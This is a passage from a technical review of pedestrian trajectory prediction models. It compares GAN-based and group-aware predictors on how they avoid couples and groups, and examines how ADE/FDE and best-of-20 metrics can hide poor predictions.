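In one constructed scene, a single person walks towards a couple. Gupta and colleagues drew 300 samples from each of two versions of the model, one with pooling and one without, both trained on real recordings. They plotted the density of the paths and their mean. They report that the version with pooling predicts that the person will go round the couple and the couple will stay together. The version without pooling does not predict this.

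That version has no information about anyone else in the scene, so it could hardly have succeeded. The comparison shows that the pooled summary moves the predictions in a sensible direction, but it can't distinguish avoiding a group from avoiding two individuals who happen to be close together. To test for group avoidance, the experimenters would have needed a second scene in which the same two people reach the same places from different directions. The plotted mean is also a poor guide because it averages detours to the left and right.

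The other picture shows four samples for a real recording in which groups walk towards each other. Gupta and colleagues report that the model keeps each couple together and changes the couples' direction to avoid a collision. They add that people might usually give way to the right, but here that would have caused a collision, so the model predicts that the couples move left. This is decent evidence that the model can learn group cohesion and avoid collisions in at least one scene. It is weaker evidence about people outside a group, since everyone who has to give way is also in one.

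Gupta and colleagues don't report a rate for either picture. They had already drawn 300 samples, so they could have counted how many passed between the couple, then done the same for every couple that somebody approached in the test recordings. Without such a count, the claim that Social GAN predicts group avoidance rests on a few scenes they selected.

### Choosing which neighbours matter

The next adversarial models mostly changed how the generator combines information about neighbours. In *SoPhie*, Sadeghian, Kosaraju and colleagues (2018) objected that taking a maximum discards information about individual people. Their model instead sorts the neighbours by distance and records how each one's encoding differs from that of the person being predicted. A small network called an attention module then assigns each neighbour a weight, which sets how much that neighbour affects the prediction.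 A second attention module does the same for parts of an image of the scene, so that the model can keep predicted paths off walls and flower beds.

Sorting preserves more about each neighbour than a maximum does, but it can make the input change abruptly when a couple approaches. Two partners walking side by side are almost equally far from someone coming towards them, so a small sideways movement can swap their places in the list. Sadeghian and colleagues mention that pedestrians avoid interrupting a handshake, but SoPhie has no component for groups, and its discriminator scores one person's path at a time.

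Amirian, Hayet and Pettré (2019), in *Social Ways*, gave the attention module three measurements that earlier research on human walking had found useful. For each neighbour they compute the distance, the bearing (the angle between the person's direction of travel and the line to the neighbour), and how close the two would come if both kept their present velocity. This last quantity is the same idea as the straight-line passing distance in Gregorj and colleagues' analysis of pairs in Japan, applied to one neighbour instead of a pair's centre. A small network compares the measurements with the neighbour's encoding to get a score $s_{ij}$, and the weights are

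$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The generator then receives the weighted sum of the neighbours' encodings, $\sum_{j\ne i} a_{ij}h_j$. If an outsider is heading for the gap between two partners, both have a small closest approach and could get a large weight. Their weighted sum may then resemble the encoding of one person walking midway between them, which might encourage a detour. This is speculative, because encodings do not average as neatly as positions. The same would happen with two strangers on opposite sides of a corridor. Amirian and colleagues did not measure whether the paths their model predicts go round groups. The discriminator, too, receives a single person's path.

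### Giving the discriminator the whole scene

Social-BiGAT, which Vineet Kosaraju and colleagues published in 2019, was an early attempt to make the discriminator account for surrounding people. It has two discriminators, one for individual paths and one that also includes the people nearby. In their 2022 table, Kothari and Alahi still mark it as lacking interaction modelling in the discriminator, because the second discriminator combines information across people only once, at the end of the prediction. It can therefore account for people's relative positions, but not for how those positions changed along the way.

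Kothari and Alahi's model, SGANv2, models interactions at every time step in both the generator and the discriminator. At each step, a module records where other people are around the pedestrian on a 12 by 12 grid of cells, each 0.6 metres wide. The generator feeds this record to an LSTM. The discriminator stacks the records for all the observed and predicted steps and passes them to a transformer, which can compare any step with any other. A discriminator like this therefore receives different inputs for a walk across an empty square and the same walk between two people who are together.

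SGANv2 also keeps the discriminator in use after training, when most GANs discard it. If a predicted path collides with somebody, the program asks the discriminator in which direction a small change would make the path more realistic, moves the path that way, and repeats:

$$\hat Y^{m+1}=\hat Y^{m}-\lambda\,\nabla L_G\big(\hat Y^{m}\big)$$

Here $L_G$ is the generator's adversarial loss, which is low when the discriminator classifies the path as real, and $\lambda$ is the step size. Each step changes the path but not the generator's weights. Kothari and Alahi allow five steps, which raises the computing time from 22 to 77 milliseconds per scene.

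They judge the models by collision rate, the share of predicted paths that come within a set distance of another person's path at the same moment. The simulated scenes in the table contain no collisions. For that comparison, they trained every model without the variety loss. The last column is the plain average of their figures for the five ETH/UCY recordings.

| Model | What the discriminator scores | Collisions, simulated scenes | Collisions, ETH/UCY |
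|---|---|---|---|
| Social GAN | one path | 24.9% | 4.2% |
| Social-BiGAT | one path, and the scene pooled once | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| SGANv2 without refinement | the scene at every step | – | 4.1% |
| SGANv2 with refinement | the scene at every step | 0.2% | 2.8% |

In the simulated scenes, giving the discriminator information about neighbours greatly reduces collisions. The 0.2% collision rate includes refinement, according to the paper's labels, but refinement removed about 70% of collisions in a similar test, so the rate without it would probably still be below 1%. When the generator's only training signal comes from the discriminator, it learns to avoid people only if the discriminator receives information about them.

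On real recordings, where the variety loss is also used, the advantage almost disappears, and SGANv2 without refinement collides about as often as Social GAN. In a separate comparison on the real scenes of TrajNet++, a benchmark built around interactions, adding interactions to the generator cut collisions from 9.6% to 3.9%, and adding them to the discriminator as well cut them to 3.1%. Kothari and Alahi conclude that both are necessary, but their figures suggest that the generator's information about neighbours matters far more, and that an interaction-aware discriminator is most useful for repairing paths after they are generated.

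Refinement does improve the collision rate, partly because the program selects paths for repair by the same criterion that the rate measures. That criterion can miss paths that cut through groups. Someone who walks midway between partners 0.8 metres apart comes no closer than 0.4 metres to either. Unless the collision distance is that large, the program won't repair the path, even if the discriminator would have scored it as unrealistic. To encourage group avoidance, the program could repair any path that crosses the line between two partners. It is untested whether the discriminator would then move the path around the couple, and it may never have learned to, because the recordings contain so few examples.

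A low collision rate can also come from predictions that are wrong in another way. Kothari and Alahi replaced the transformer in SGANv2's discriminator with an LSTM. This version had a collision rate of only 0.8% in the simulated scenes, but its pedestrians tended to stop instead of continuing towards their goals.

AA-SGAN, which Mirko Zaffaroni and colleagues presented in 2024, addresses the shortage of training data instead. Simulators and video games can supply any number of labelled trajectories, but simulated people do not walk quite like real ones. Zaffaroni and colleagues add a network that alters the synthetic trajectories during training, using a discriminator to make them more like recorded ones, and train a Social GAN on the result. They report clear gains in accuracy on real recordings. The approach could in principle supply the thousands of encounters with couples that ETH/UCY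 lacks, but somebody would first have to program the simulated pedestrians to walk around couples.

### Mode collapse

Mode collapse is the opposite failure to a fan of evenly spread samples. A mode is one of the distinct possible outcomes, such as passing a couple on the left or on the right. A collapsed generator produces only one or a few modes, whatever random numbers it receives.

GANs are prone to mode collapse because the discriminator scores samples one at a time. If every sample passes the couple on the right, each may look just like a recorded path, and no single score shows that the left side is missing. The discriminator may eventually learn that a path on the right is more likely to be generated than recorded. The generator can then switch all its samples to the left, and the two networks may keep adjusting to each other without converging. A collapsed forecast is dangerous for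 a robot because it makes the left side look free when half of all pedestrians go there.

Gupta and colleagues found that without the variety loss their samples did not cover all the plausible futures, and they present that loss as the solution. Amirian and colleagues tested this claim on an artificial dataset because they found few clear forks in the real recordings. Paths start from six points on a circle, head for the centre, and split into three branches per starting point, so a good model should produce three distinct futures for every start. They trained several kinds of GAN with the same basic network and drew 128 samples for each start. The plain GAN missed branches, as did versions with an ordinary distance loss or with the variety loss at $k=20$. Info-GAN and a GAN whose generator is trained to account for the discriminator's next ten updates preserved nearly all the branches.

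*Social Ways* uses Info-GAN, which adds a short code $c$ to the random input and trains another network to recover $c$ from the finished path. That network can recover the code only if the generator uses it, so different codes have to produce visibly different paths. Amirian and colleagues also dropped the distance loss because they found that it sped up training but made collapse worse. Their model had lower best-of-20 errors than Social GAN on ETH and HOTEL but higher ADE on both ZARA recordings, where they think paths vary less because the walkway is narrower.

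Results on small artificial tests like this one depend a lot on how the training goes. In their 2019 paper, Kothari and Alahi also used a path with three possible continuations. They stopped training Social GAN before its samples covered all three, then continued with the adversarial loss alone. The samples then spread to all three, the opposite of what one would expect from a loss that causes collapse. The adversarial loss seems able to separate the branches if the generator is already close to them, but not reliably from the start.

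The most realistic of these tests is in the SGANv2 paper. It uses Forking Paths, a dataset in which several people steered a pedestrian through a simulated copy of a recorded scene, giving the same observed path several possible continuations. The chosen ZARA1 scene has four main continuations. Kothari and Alahi found that training with the variety loss alone produced evenly spread paths, Social GAN's training collapsed to a single behaviour, and Info-GAN recovered only some of the four. SGANv2 covered all four after a change to its adversarial loss, and refinement made the weaker ones more accurate. The evidence is again a set of pictures of a single scene, and the test doesn't involve a couple.

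### Why other families took over

Later researchers mostly switched from GANs to variational, diffusion and flow-matching models. Accuracy alone would have been reason enough, since by 2020 the variational model Trajectron++ had about a third of Social GAN's best-of-20 error on ETH/UCY. Ease of training probably mattered too. Whoever trains a GAN has to keep the generator and discriminator in balance, and because their losses depend on each other, a falling generator loss may mean either better paths or a weaker discriminator.

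Diffusion models avoid this because they are trained without a discriminator, using only the squared error in the network's estimate of the noise as the loss. Early in denoising, that estimate implies a path near the average of the left and right detours. Once the partly denoised path leans slightly to one side, the next estimate shifts towards that side too, and the finished path goes round that way. The model can therefore produce both detours without a variety loss.

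Kothari and Alahi defend GANs by arguing that a discriminator penalises every unrealistic sample, whereas variational models are trained with a distance-based loss and produce poor samples when the future is uncertain. Their results on ETH/UCY give this reasonable argument little support, since the variational model they tested had an average collision rate of 4.6%, only slightly above Social GAN's 4.2%.

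Switching to a diffusion model doesn't add a rule about groups either, because the diffusion loss has no term for how an outsider moves near a couple. Like Social GAN, a diffusion model can learn to predict paths around couples only from recorded detours, and only if its summary of the neighbours shows that two of them are together.

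## Building groups into the model

Social GAN must infer from separate tracks that two people are together. Several teams have since added a group module, a component that sorts people into groups and passes the result to the rest of the network. These modules usually lower ADE and FDE, but the ablations suggest that correct grouping accounts for little of the gain. None of the experiments measures how often an outsider's predicted path cuts through a group.

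### Groups as a by-product

*GD-GAN* (Fernando, Denman and colleagues, 2018) trains an adversarial model to predict paths, then looks for groups in the model's internal activations. To predict a person's path, the generator combines that person's encoded track with those of the nearest people to the left, to the right and in front, giving closer people more weight. The discriminator receives this combined encoding along with the path, so unlike the discriminator in Social GAN, it has some information about who is nearby.

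The program then compresses the generator's activations for different people with t-SNE, which places similar activations close together on a map, and clusters the map with DBSCAN. It treats people with similar activations as a group.

This works fairly well, even though the model had no group labels. In the ETH recording, 91% of the pairs it identified were real companions, and it found 84% of the real pairs. In the denser Student003 recording, the figures were 82% and 63% (or 80% and 68% in another table of the same paper). Adding hand-designed features such as path similarity did not improve detection, so the activations already seem to contain most of the information those features provide.

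But the generator never receives the groups, so they can't change a predicted path. Fernando and colleagues report an ADE of 0.63 metres on ETH, against 0.92 for Social GAN, and that difference must come from other parts of the model. These figures aren't comparable with the usual ones, because the models observed 15 frames and predicted the next 15.

### One node for a whole group

GP-Graph does use groups to predict. Bae, Park and Jeon, in *Learning Pedestrian Group Representations for Multi-modal Trajectory Prediction*, built it as a wrapper around an existing predictor, and it needs no group labels either. A small network converts each person's past track $X_i$ into features $F(X_i)$. Two people are companions if their features differ by no more than a threshold $\pi$. Each group $G_k$ then becomes a single node, whose track $Z_k$ is the mean of its members' tracks:

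$$\lVert F(X_i)-F(X_j)\rVert\le\pi \qquad\qquad Z_k=\frac{1}{|G_k|}\sum_{i\in G_k}X_i$$

Training adjusts the threshold along with the rest of the network. A yes-or-no decision about membership doesn't show which way to move the threshold, so GP-Graph predicts with the hard groups but calculates training updates as if membership faded out gradually around the threshold.

Suppose a couple, A and B, walk down a corridor towards three friends, C, D and E, who are walking abreast. Let the feature distances be 0.4 for A and B, 0.6 for C and D, 0.7 for D and E, 1.2 for C and E, and more than 3 for any two people from opposite sides. With the threshold at 1, where it starts in training, the companion pairs are A–B, C–D and D–E. GP-Graph merges pairs that share a member, so C and E are in the same group because each is paired with D, although they are not a companion pair themselves.

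At the last observed step, A and B are at (0, 0.4) and (0, −0.4), in metres, and C, D and E are at (6, 0.8), (6, 0) and (6, −0.8). Pooling replaces A and B with one node at (0, 0) and C, D and E with another at (6, 0), and does the same at every earlier step. The base predictor then runs three times with the same weights. The first run covers all ten pairs among the five people, the second covers only the four pairs of companions, and the third covers the single pair of group nodes, which the predictor treats as two walkers six metres apart.

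Unpooling copies one node's output to A and B, and the other's to C, D and E. A final network merges each person's results from the three runs into a prediction.

For each future it samples, GP-Graph draws one random vector for the couple, A and B, and another for the three friends, C, D and E. Suppose each vector decided only whether a person passes on the left or the right, with equal odds. If everyone had a separate vector, the couple would stay together in half of the samples, the three friends in a quarter, and both groups in an eighth. Sharing a vector within each group would keep both groups together in every sample.

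However, the two groups still choose independently, so in half of the samples they would both move towards the same wall and block each other again, unless the rest of the network prevented it. A single vector for the whole scene could coordinate them, as it can in Social GAN, but Bae and colleagues object that sharing a vector makes everyone's sampled path lean the same way.

### Other ways to draw the groups

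*GroupNet* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) represents groups with hyperedges, which are graph edges that can link any number of people instead of only two. For each person, the module looks for the set of $K$ people, including that person, whose past tracks have the most closely related learned encodings. It combines the members' encodings, estimates how strong their interaction is and which of several learned types it belongs to, and sends the result back to every member. It repeats this for several values of $K$ and also models ordinary pairs.

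The choice of $K$ therefore determines what counts as a group. For ETH/UCY, Xu and colleagues use two values, half of the people present and all of them. An average frame has about 15 people, so the groups contain seven or eight people, or all 15. A couple appears only as one ordinary pair among many. On this dataset, GroupNet summarizes the crowd more than it models who is walking with whom. Xu and colleagues do show that it can recover groups, but their example is a simulation of six particles, in which a bar connects three and a spring connects two.

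Zou, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Socialality Anchors*, published in September, object to using one fixed grouping rule for everybody. Their network reads person $i$'s track and outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, $\tau_i^a$ for distance and $\tau_i^b$ for speed. Write $p_i$ for the straight-line distance that person $i$ covers during a short window, which includes a few predicted steps as well as observed ones. Person $j$ belongs to $i$'s group if

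$$\max_t\frac{\lVert x_j^t-x_i^t\rVert}{p_i}<1+\tau_i^a \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left|\frac{p_j}{p_i}-1\right|<|\tau_i^b|$$

If $i$ covers five metres and the two numbers are 0 and 0.2, then $j$ must stay within five metres throughout and cover between four and six. Each person has their own rule, so A can count B as a companion without B counting A. When people stand still, their $p_i$ is close to zero and the permitted distance shrinks to almost nothing, so two people chatting on the spot do not count as a group.

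The network then encodes companions' tracks directly but summarizes everyone else with averages. It uses the mean distance, relative heading and distance walked for people ahead on the left, and the same three averages for people ahead on the right. For people behind, it uses only the mean distance.

Social Graph Mamba, which Nguyen and Liu presented in August 2026, gives each person a probability of belonging to each of several communities. It adds features of the likely communities to the person's own, and later processes members of the same community one after another. To find communities without labels, it uses a loss based on how strongly people interact:

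$$L_{\text{cut}}=-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(S^\top A S)}{\mathrm{Tr}(S^\top D S)}$$

Here $S$ holds the membership probabilities, $A$ the interaction strength between each pair of people, and $D$ each person's total interaction strength. The loss falls as more of the interaction takes place inside communities, and it reaches its minimum of −1 if everybody belongs to one community. Nguyen and Liu deliberately leave out the usual penalty for unbalanced sizes, so only the trajectory loss can discourage the model from putting everybody in one community. Their picture of one scene shows several separate groups, so this doesn't always happen.

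A more serious problem is that the interaction strength rises when two people are about to collide, as well as when they are close or walking in the same direction. With the paper's constants, two companions 0.8 metres apart have a strength of about 1.2, whereas two strangers one second from a head-on collision have about 2.0. If the loss uses these strengths, as the paper implies, it pushes an oncoming stranger into the companions' community just when it matters most to keep them separate. Zou and colleagues make the same objection to graph-based grouping in general, pointing out that people also interact strongly with a fast passer-by they are trying to avoid.

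### How many centimetres a group module adds

Three of the designs have scores with and without grouping under the usual ETH/UCY protocol. Bae and colleagues added GP-Graph to two graph networks (Social-STGCNN and SGCN), a transformer (STAR) and a model that first predicts where each person will end up (PECNet). Xu and colleagues added GroupNet to Trajectron++ and to a plain variational model. Socialality is compared with a version that has no grouping rule, and the averages come from Zou and colleagues' figures for the five recordings. All scores are for the best of 20 samples.

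| Module | Base model | Without module, ADE / FDE (m) | With module, ADE / FDE (m) | Gain (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP-Graph | Social-STGCNN | 0.45 / 0.76 | 0.29 / 0.49 | 16 / 27 |
| GP-Graph | SGCN | 0.37 / 0.65 | 0.23 / 0.39 | 14 / 26 |
| GP-Graph | PECNet | 0.33 / 0.60 | 0.29 / 0.44 | 4 / 16 |
| GP-Graph | STAR | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0 / 9 |
| GroupNet | plain variational | 0.28 / 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.44 | 3 / 6 |
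| GroupNet | Trajectron++ | 0.19 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.38 | 0 / 3 |
| Socialality | own network | 0.25 / 0.46 | 0.17 / 0.29 | 8 / 17 |

GP-Graph and GroupNet both help less when the base model is already good. The gain also depends on which base-model score one uses. Bae and colleagues give PECNet an ADE / FDE of 0.33 / 0.60 metres, but Xu and colleagues and Nguyen and Liu both list it at 0.29 / 0.48. Compared with the latter score, GP-Graph improves FDE by 4 centimetres but does not improve ADE.

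It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from grouping. In GP-Graph's ablations on SGCN, which are the most informative, the group nodes matter most. Running the predictor on them alone gives 0.25 / 0.44, compared with 0.32 / 0.55 on companions alone. However, an off-the-shelf pooling method, which keeps the people with the highest learned scores whether or not they walk together, already cuts the FDE from 65 to 45 centimetres. GP-Graph's own pooling cuts it to 39, so about 20 of the 26 centimetres of improvement don't require real groups. When Bae and colleagues replaced the learned groups with hand-labelled ones, the FDE improved by only another 1 centimetre in ETH and 2 in HOTEL.

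A bad grouping can still make predictions worse. Forcing the number of nodes to be half the number of people gave a score of 0.35 / 0.58, nearly as poor as SGCN's without groups.

Most of Socialality's gain comes from one recording. On ETH, the ADE falls from 0.51 to 0.23 metres, while on the other four recordings the average gain is about 3 centimetres in ADE and 4 in FDE. When Zou and colleagues kept the grouping component but left every pedestrian's group empty, the ADE on ETH was still 0.24 metres. Almost all of the improvement on ETH must therefore come from how the network represents surrounding people.

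They also assigned 20% to 80% of neighbours to each person's group at random, which made the average ADE less than 1 centimetre worse than with learned groups. Putting every neighbour in the group made it about 4 centimetres worse. These figures support the conclusion that it helps to treat some neighbours differently from others, but that it hardly matters which ones. This is weaker than Zou and colleagues' conclusion that the model benefits from structured groups and not from arbitrary ones.

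Nguyen and Liu tested their group module only in simulated crowds, predicting two seconds ahead. Removing the module raised the best-of-20 ADE from 4.9 to 5.1 centimetres and the FDE from 8.1 to 8.5. They did not test the module separately in their robot trials, and they leave deploying the full group-aware version on robots to future work.

### Staying together and going around

GP-Graph, Socialality and Social Graph Mamba can plausibly help with group cohesion, because each gives companions a special influence on one another's forecasts. For group avoidance, an outsider's forecast must instead depend on the fact that two other people are together.

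GP-Graph has the clearest way of building groups into the model. It represents a couple as a node at the midpoint between them, where a lone walker approaching them should not go. The model can then apply what it has learned about avoiding one person to avoiding the gap. However, the node has no width, so the run of the predictor that uses it cannot distinguish a pair 0.8 metres apart from a pair three metres apart. Bae and colleagues also report that the grouping module sometimes misses a group that splits to let somebody through. They regard this as harmless, or even useful, because the members can then move differently. But it makes avoidance awkward to judge, because the group disappears from the model in exactly the encounters being studied.

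Some indirect evidence suggests that GP-Graph's groups improve behaviour. Adding them to SGCN reduced the collision rate from 2.8% to 1.9%, whereas the rate with an off-the-shelf pooling method was 3.0%. Real groups therefore seem to matter for collisions, unlike for FDE. But the rate covers every pair of people, so the improvement may come from companions who no longer bump into each other. The evidence for sharing random numbers within a group consists of pictures of selected scenes. Sharing them left ADE and FDE unchanged because best-of-20 scoring picks each person's best sample separately. The comparison doesn't include collision rates.

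Socialality has no comparable way of representing groups that a pedestrian doesn't belong to. It treats both members of a passing couple as people outside the pedestrian's own group. If the partners approach on opposite sides of the pedestrian's line of travel, one is averaged into the left side and the other into the right, and neither average shows that they are together. The model may predict cohesion well, but it has no direct way to learn that the gap between a couple differs from a gap between strangers. Zou and colleagues support the model with ADE, FDE and pictures, some of which show how the groups change when an artificial neighbour is inserted.

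GroupNet's large hyperedges combine the couple with half the crowd or more, and its pedestrian results are also limited to ADE and FDE. Social Graph Mamba could account for the couple when predicting an outsider's path, because its last stage passes information across all the communities. But if the model has put the outsider in the couple's community, it no longer separates the couple from the person who should walk around them. As evidence for the group module, Nguyen and Liu give distance errors and a picture of the groups it finds.

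### Whether predictors need explicit groups

The best argument for a group module is that ETH/UCY contains few examples of people going around groups. A model that treats a couple as one walker can apply what it learns from the far more common examples of one person avoiding another. Companions also make shared decisions, such as which side of a lamp post to pass, so it makes sense to predict one choice for both of them. A model that draws separate random numbers for each person cannot do this. And a robot whose planner steers around groups has to identify them anyway.

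In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) give further reason to doubt that ordinary training is enough. They removed neighbours from scenes in different combinations and measured how much each one contributed to a model's accuracy. On ETH/UCY, Trajectron++ and PECNet relied on the person's own past and got practically nothing from the neighbours, and a model that doesn't use information about neighbours can't have learned to go around couples.

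But the same study also found that the models did use information about other people on recordings of basketball games, where players constantly react to each other. The models can learn interactions when doing so improves their predictions, so better data may be more useful than a group module. In GroupNet's own basketball experiments, an attention mechanism that handles only pairs scored 1.16 / 1.74 metres at four seconds, and GroupNet scored 1.13 / 1.69. Pairwise attention alone provided most of the improvement over a version that encodes each player separately. GD-GAN found companions using a predictor's activations, which also suggests that predictors learn something about groups without a group module.

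A model can also distinguish kinds of interaction without assigning people to groups. *Learn to Quantify Social Interaction with Constraints for Pedestrian Walking* (Shi, 2026) sorts the relation between each pair of people into one of three types, which the network learns in training. One type is most common among people walking side by side, and another among people who meet head-on at close range. With a single prediction per person on ETH/UCY, a version using attention alone had an ADE/FDE of 0.58 / 1.22 metres, and adding the three types improved this to 0.41 / 0.78. An extra loss meant to keep the types distinct worsened the result to 0.46 / 1.10, although Shi describes it as beneficial. The relations can change at every step, so nobody has to decide whether a group has dissolved. But they describe how one person relates to each neighbour, and an outsider also needs to know how two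 neighbours relate to each other.

The main risk of explicit groups is wrong labels. If a model merges two strangers into one node, it may predict that people will walk around the pair when they would walk between them. If it briefly splits a couple, it no longer represents the reason for a detour. Soft membership reduces the damage from a single wrong decision but makes it harder to check which people the model has grouped.

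The evidence on accuracy favours the sceptics, since correct group labels improve predictions by only 1 or 2 centimetres and random labels worsen them by less than 1. We can't infer much about avoidance from these results, because outsiders rarely head for the middle of a group in ETH/UCY. A model could get every such case wrong with little effect on its average error. A direct test would be to run GP-Graph with and without its group nodes on the Osaka encounters and count the predicted paths that pass between the partners.

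## Reading ADE and FDE: what they reward and what they hide

Suppose a couple walking 0.8 metres apart approach a lone walker whose straight path runs midway between them. Everyone walks at 1.3 metres per second. The walker moves right to go around the couple, then returns to the original line. At the twelve predicted steps, the walker is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 metres to the right of that line. The walker passes the couple around the sixth and seventh steps, 0.6 metres outside the nearer partner.

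The table scores four wrong predictions against this recording. The first three get the walker's forward progress exactly right.

| Prediction | Between the couple? | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | yes | 0.50 | 0 |
| The same detour, but on the left | no | 1.00 | 0 |
| A detour on the right, twice as wide | no | 0.50 | 0 |
| The recorded detour, 15% too slow | no | 0.51 | 0.94 |

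The straight prediction, which cuts between the couple, has an ADE of 0.50 metres because its twelve sideways errors add up to 6 metres. The detour on the left is just as polite as the recorded one, but it is off by twice as much at every step, so its ADE is 1 metre. The first three predictions have the same FDE because the walker is back on the original line by the last step. The fourth is polite and goes round the correct side, but it falls about 8 centimetres further behind at each step and has the worst FDE.

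ADE measures only the distance to one recorded path, so it neither rewards nor penalises a prediction for cutting through a couple. If half of all walkers go right and half go left, a model that always predicts the right-hand detour has an error of 0 half the time and 1.00 metres the other half. Its average is 0.50 metres, the same as for the straight line. If 60% go right, its average falls to 0.40 metres, which is lower than the straight line's 0.50.

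### The best of 20 samples

Suppose a model draws 20 samples for this walker. Nineteen go straight between the couple and one matches the recording exactly. The minADE and minFDE are both zero, a perfect score, although 95% of the samples intrude. A second model sends all 20 samples round the couple on the right, but makes the detour a fifth too wide. None of its samples intrude, yet its minADE is 0.10 metres, so it would rank below the first model in a results table.

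A robot can't use the perfect sample, because finding it requires comparing all 20 with the walker's actual path, which isn't known until 4.8 seconds later. If the robot picks a sample at random, 19 times out of 20 it will pick one that predicts the walker will go between the couple. Averaging the samples doesn't help either, since the average path stays within 5 centimetres of the middle of the gap. A robot that weighs all 20 samples will treat the space to the right of the couple as almost certainly free, and may drive into it just as the walker arrives. Some models attach a probability to each sample, so the robot could choose the most likely one. But best-of-20 scoring ignores those probabilities, so a good score is no evidence that they are right.

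The number of samples matters a great deal. If a share $p$ of a model's samples takes the correct detour, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent samples does so is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With 20 samples, the chance that at least one takes the correct detour is 95% for a model that predicts it in only 14% of its samples, and nearly 100% for a model that predicts it in half. The two models would have similar scores, although the first is usually wrong. With three samples, the chances are 36% and 88%. *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (2020), which introduced the TrajNet++ benchmark, recommends three samples instead of 20 for similar reasons. Finet and colleagues would prefer to plot the error against the number of samples, or to use the number of samples the robot's planner has time to consider, such as five.

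### Twenty guesses without a model

Kothari and Alahi showed that a predictor can do well at best-of-20 with very little information. Their rule takes a person's last observed velocity and combines five directions (straight on, and 25 or 50 degrees to either side) with four speeds (25%, 75%, 100% and 125% of the current speed) to produce 20 spread-out paths. It needs no training and ignores everyone else.

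They compared it with their own SGANv2 and three other learned models: the graph networks STGAT and Social-STGCNN, and a transformer that predicts each person separately. The averages below come from their figures for the five ETH/UCY recordings. They round those figures to one decimal place, so differences of a few centimetres mean little.

| Predictor | Best of 20, ADE / FDE (m) | Best of 3, ADE / FDE (m) |
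|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread guesses | 0.32 / 0.58 | 0.62 / 1.24 |
| STGAT | 0.38 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 1.20 |
| SGANv2 | 0.42 / 0.72 | 0.54 / 1.08 |
| Social-STGCNN | 0.42 / 0.72 | 0.60 / 1.12 |
| Transformer | 0.44 / 0.68 | 0.94 / 1.76 |

The guesses have the lowest errors when only the best of 20 is scored. With the best of three, they have higher errors than every learned model except the transformer, which has a high average error because of one very poor result on UNIV. They also collide with other people in about 7% of cases, compared with 2.8% for SGANv2.

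The rule would handle the walker and the couple badly, but the score wouldn't show it. All four of its straight-ahead paths run through the middle of the gap between the couple. The paths at 25 degrees miss the couple but keep going outwards and never return to the original line. Of the 20 guesses, the straight path at the present speed is closest to the recording, so the rule's score is that path's ADE of 0.50 metres, even though the path cuts between the couple.

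The best of the newer diffusion and flow-matching models score about 0.2 / 0.3 metres (ADE / FDE) on ETH/UCY, well below what an evenly spread fan of guesses achieves. A model therefore has to learn something about how people walk to get a very low best-of-20 score, but it can get that score with few of its samples in the right place.

### Tuning a model to its score

Best-of-20 scoring counts only the sample closest to the true path, and Social GAN's variety loss trains the model for the same goal. In Gupta and colleagues' table, training with this loss lowered the best-of-20 ADE from 0.67 to 0.58 metres. This 9-centimetre gain is slightly larger than the 7 centimetres gained by scoring the best of 20 samples instead of a single one. Some of the gain is real, because the samples cover more of the plausible futures, but the score doesn't measure whether the other 19 samples got better or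 worse.

*Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) examines the same problem in road traffic. It uses the Waymo benchmark, where a model predicts six eight-second paths for each car, pedestrian or other road user. The benchmark's scores include minFDE and soft mAP. Soft mAP runs from 0 to 1 (higher is better) and checks whether a path ends inside a window around the true endpoint. It gives no extra credit for several paths in the same window, so it favours a spread of destinations.

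Their network outputs a probability distribution instead of six fixed paths, and a separate step chooses the six. To minimise minFDE, this step draws many samples and moves six endpoints until the average distance from a sample to its nearest endpoint is as small as possible. To maximise soft mAP, it repeatedly picks the endpoint that covers the most uncovered samples.

The same network had a minFDE of 1.03 metres and a soft mAP of 0.16 when its six paths were chosen for distance, and a minFDE of 1.33 metres and a soft mAP of 0.50 when they were chosen for coverage. The selection alone accounts for the 30-centimetre difference in minFDE. (That difference isn't comparable with one on ETH/UCY, since cars travel much farther in eight seconds than pedestrians do in five.) Knoche and colleagues note that some teams even train a separate model for each score. They recommend training for an accurate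 distribution and choosing the paths in a later step. That seems right for a robot too, because its planner needs the probability of each future, which doesn't depend on how a benchmark scores predictions.

### Social GAN with and without pooling

Social GAN's version without pooling has lower average ADE and FDE (0.58 / 1.18 metres) than the version with pooling (0.61 / 1.21 metres), but Gupta and colleagues judge the pooled paths to be more socially plausible.

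The average conceals a large difference between recordings.

| Recording | Without pooling, ADE / FDE (m) | With pooling, ADE / FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| ETH | 0.81 / 1.52 | 0.87 / 1.62 |
| HOTEL | 0.72 / 1.61 | 0.67 / 1.37 |
| UNIV | 0.60 / 1.26 | 0.76 / 1.52 |
| ZARA1 | 0.34 / 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.68 |
| ZARA2 | 0.42 / 0.84 | 0.42 / 0.84 |

Without UNIV, the two versions are within a centimetre of each other on ADE, and the one with pooling is about 4 centimetres better on FDE. Nearly all the evidence against pooling comes from UNIV, the most crowded recording, where information about other people should be most useful. One possible reason is that when UNIV is the test, every training recording is less crowded, so the pooling module has to summarise more people than it usually did in training. If so, pooling did worse because it generalised poorly to denser crowds, which has little to do with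 whether its paths are polite.

None of this shows that Gupta and colleagues are right about the pooled paths. The pooled model may predict more acceptable paths that happen to differ from the recorded ones, like the detour on the left. Or it may be no better than the other version outside the few scenes they selected. ADE and FDE can't distinguish between these possibilities, whichever version scores better.

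### Gaps of one centimetre

The 3 centimetres between the two versions of Social GAN would count as a wide gap today. In *Social-Implicit*, Mohamed, Zhu and colleagues (2022) observed that successive leading models on ETH/UCY differed by about 1 centimetre in ADE and a few centimetres in FDE. They pointed out that a 1-centimetre difference could come from errors in marking people's positions in the video. It could also be luck, since every evaluation draws new random samples and a team can run it several times and report the best result.

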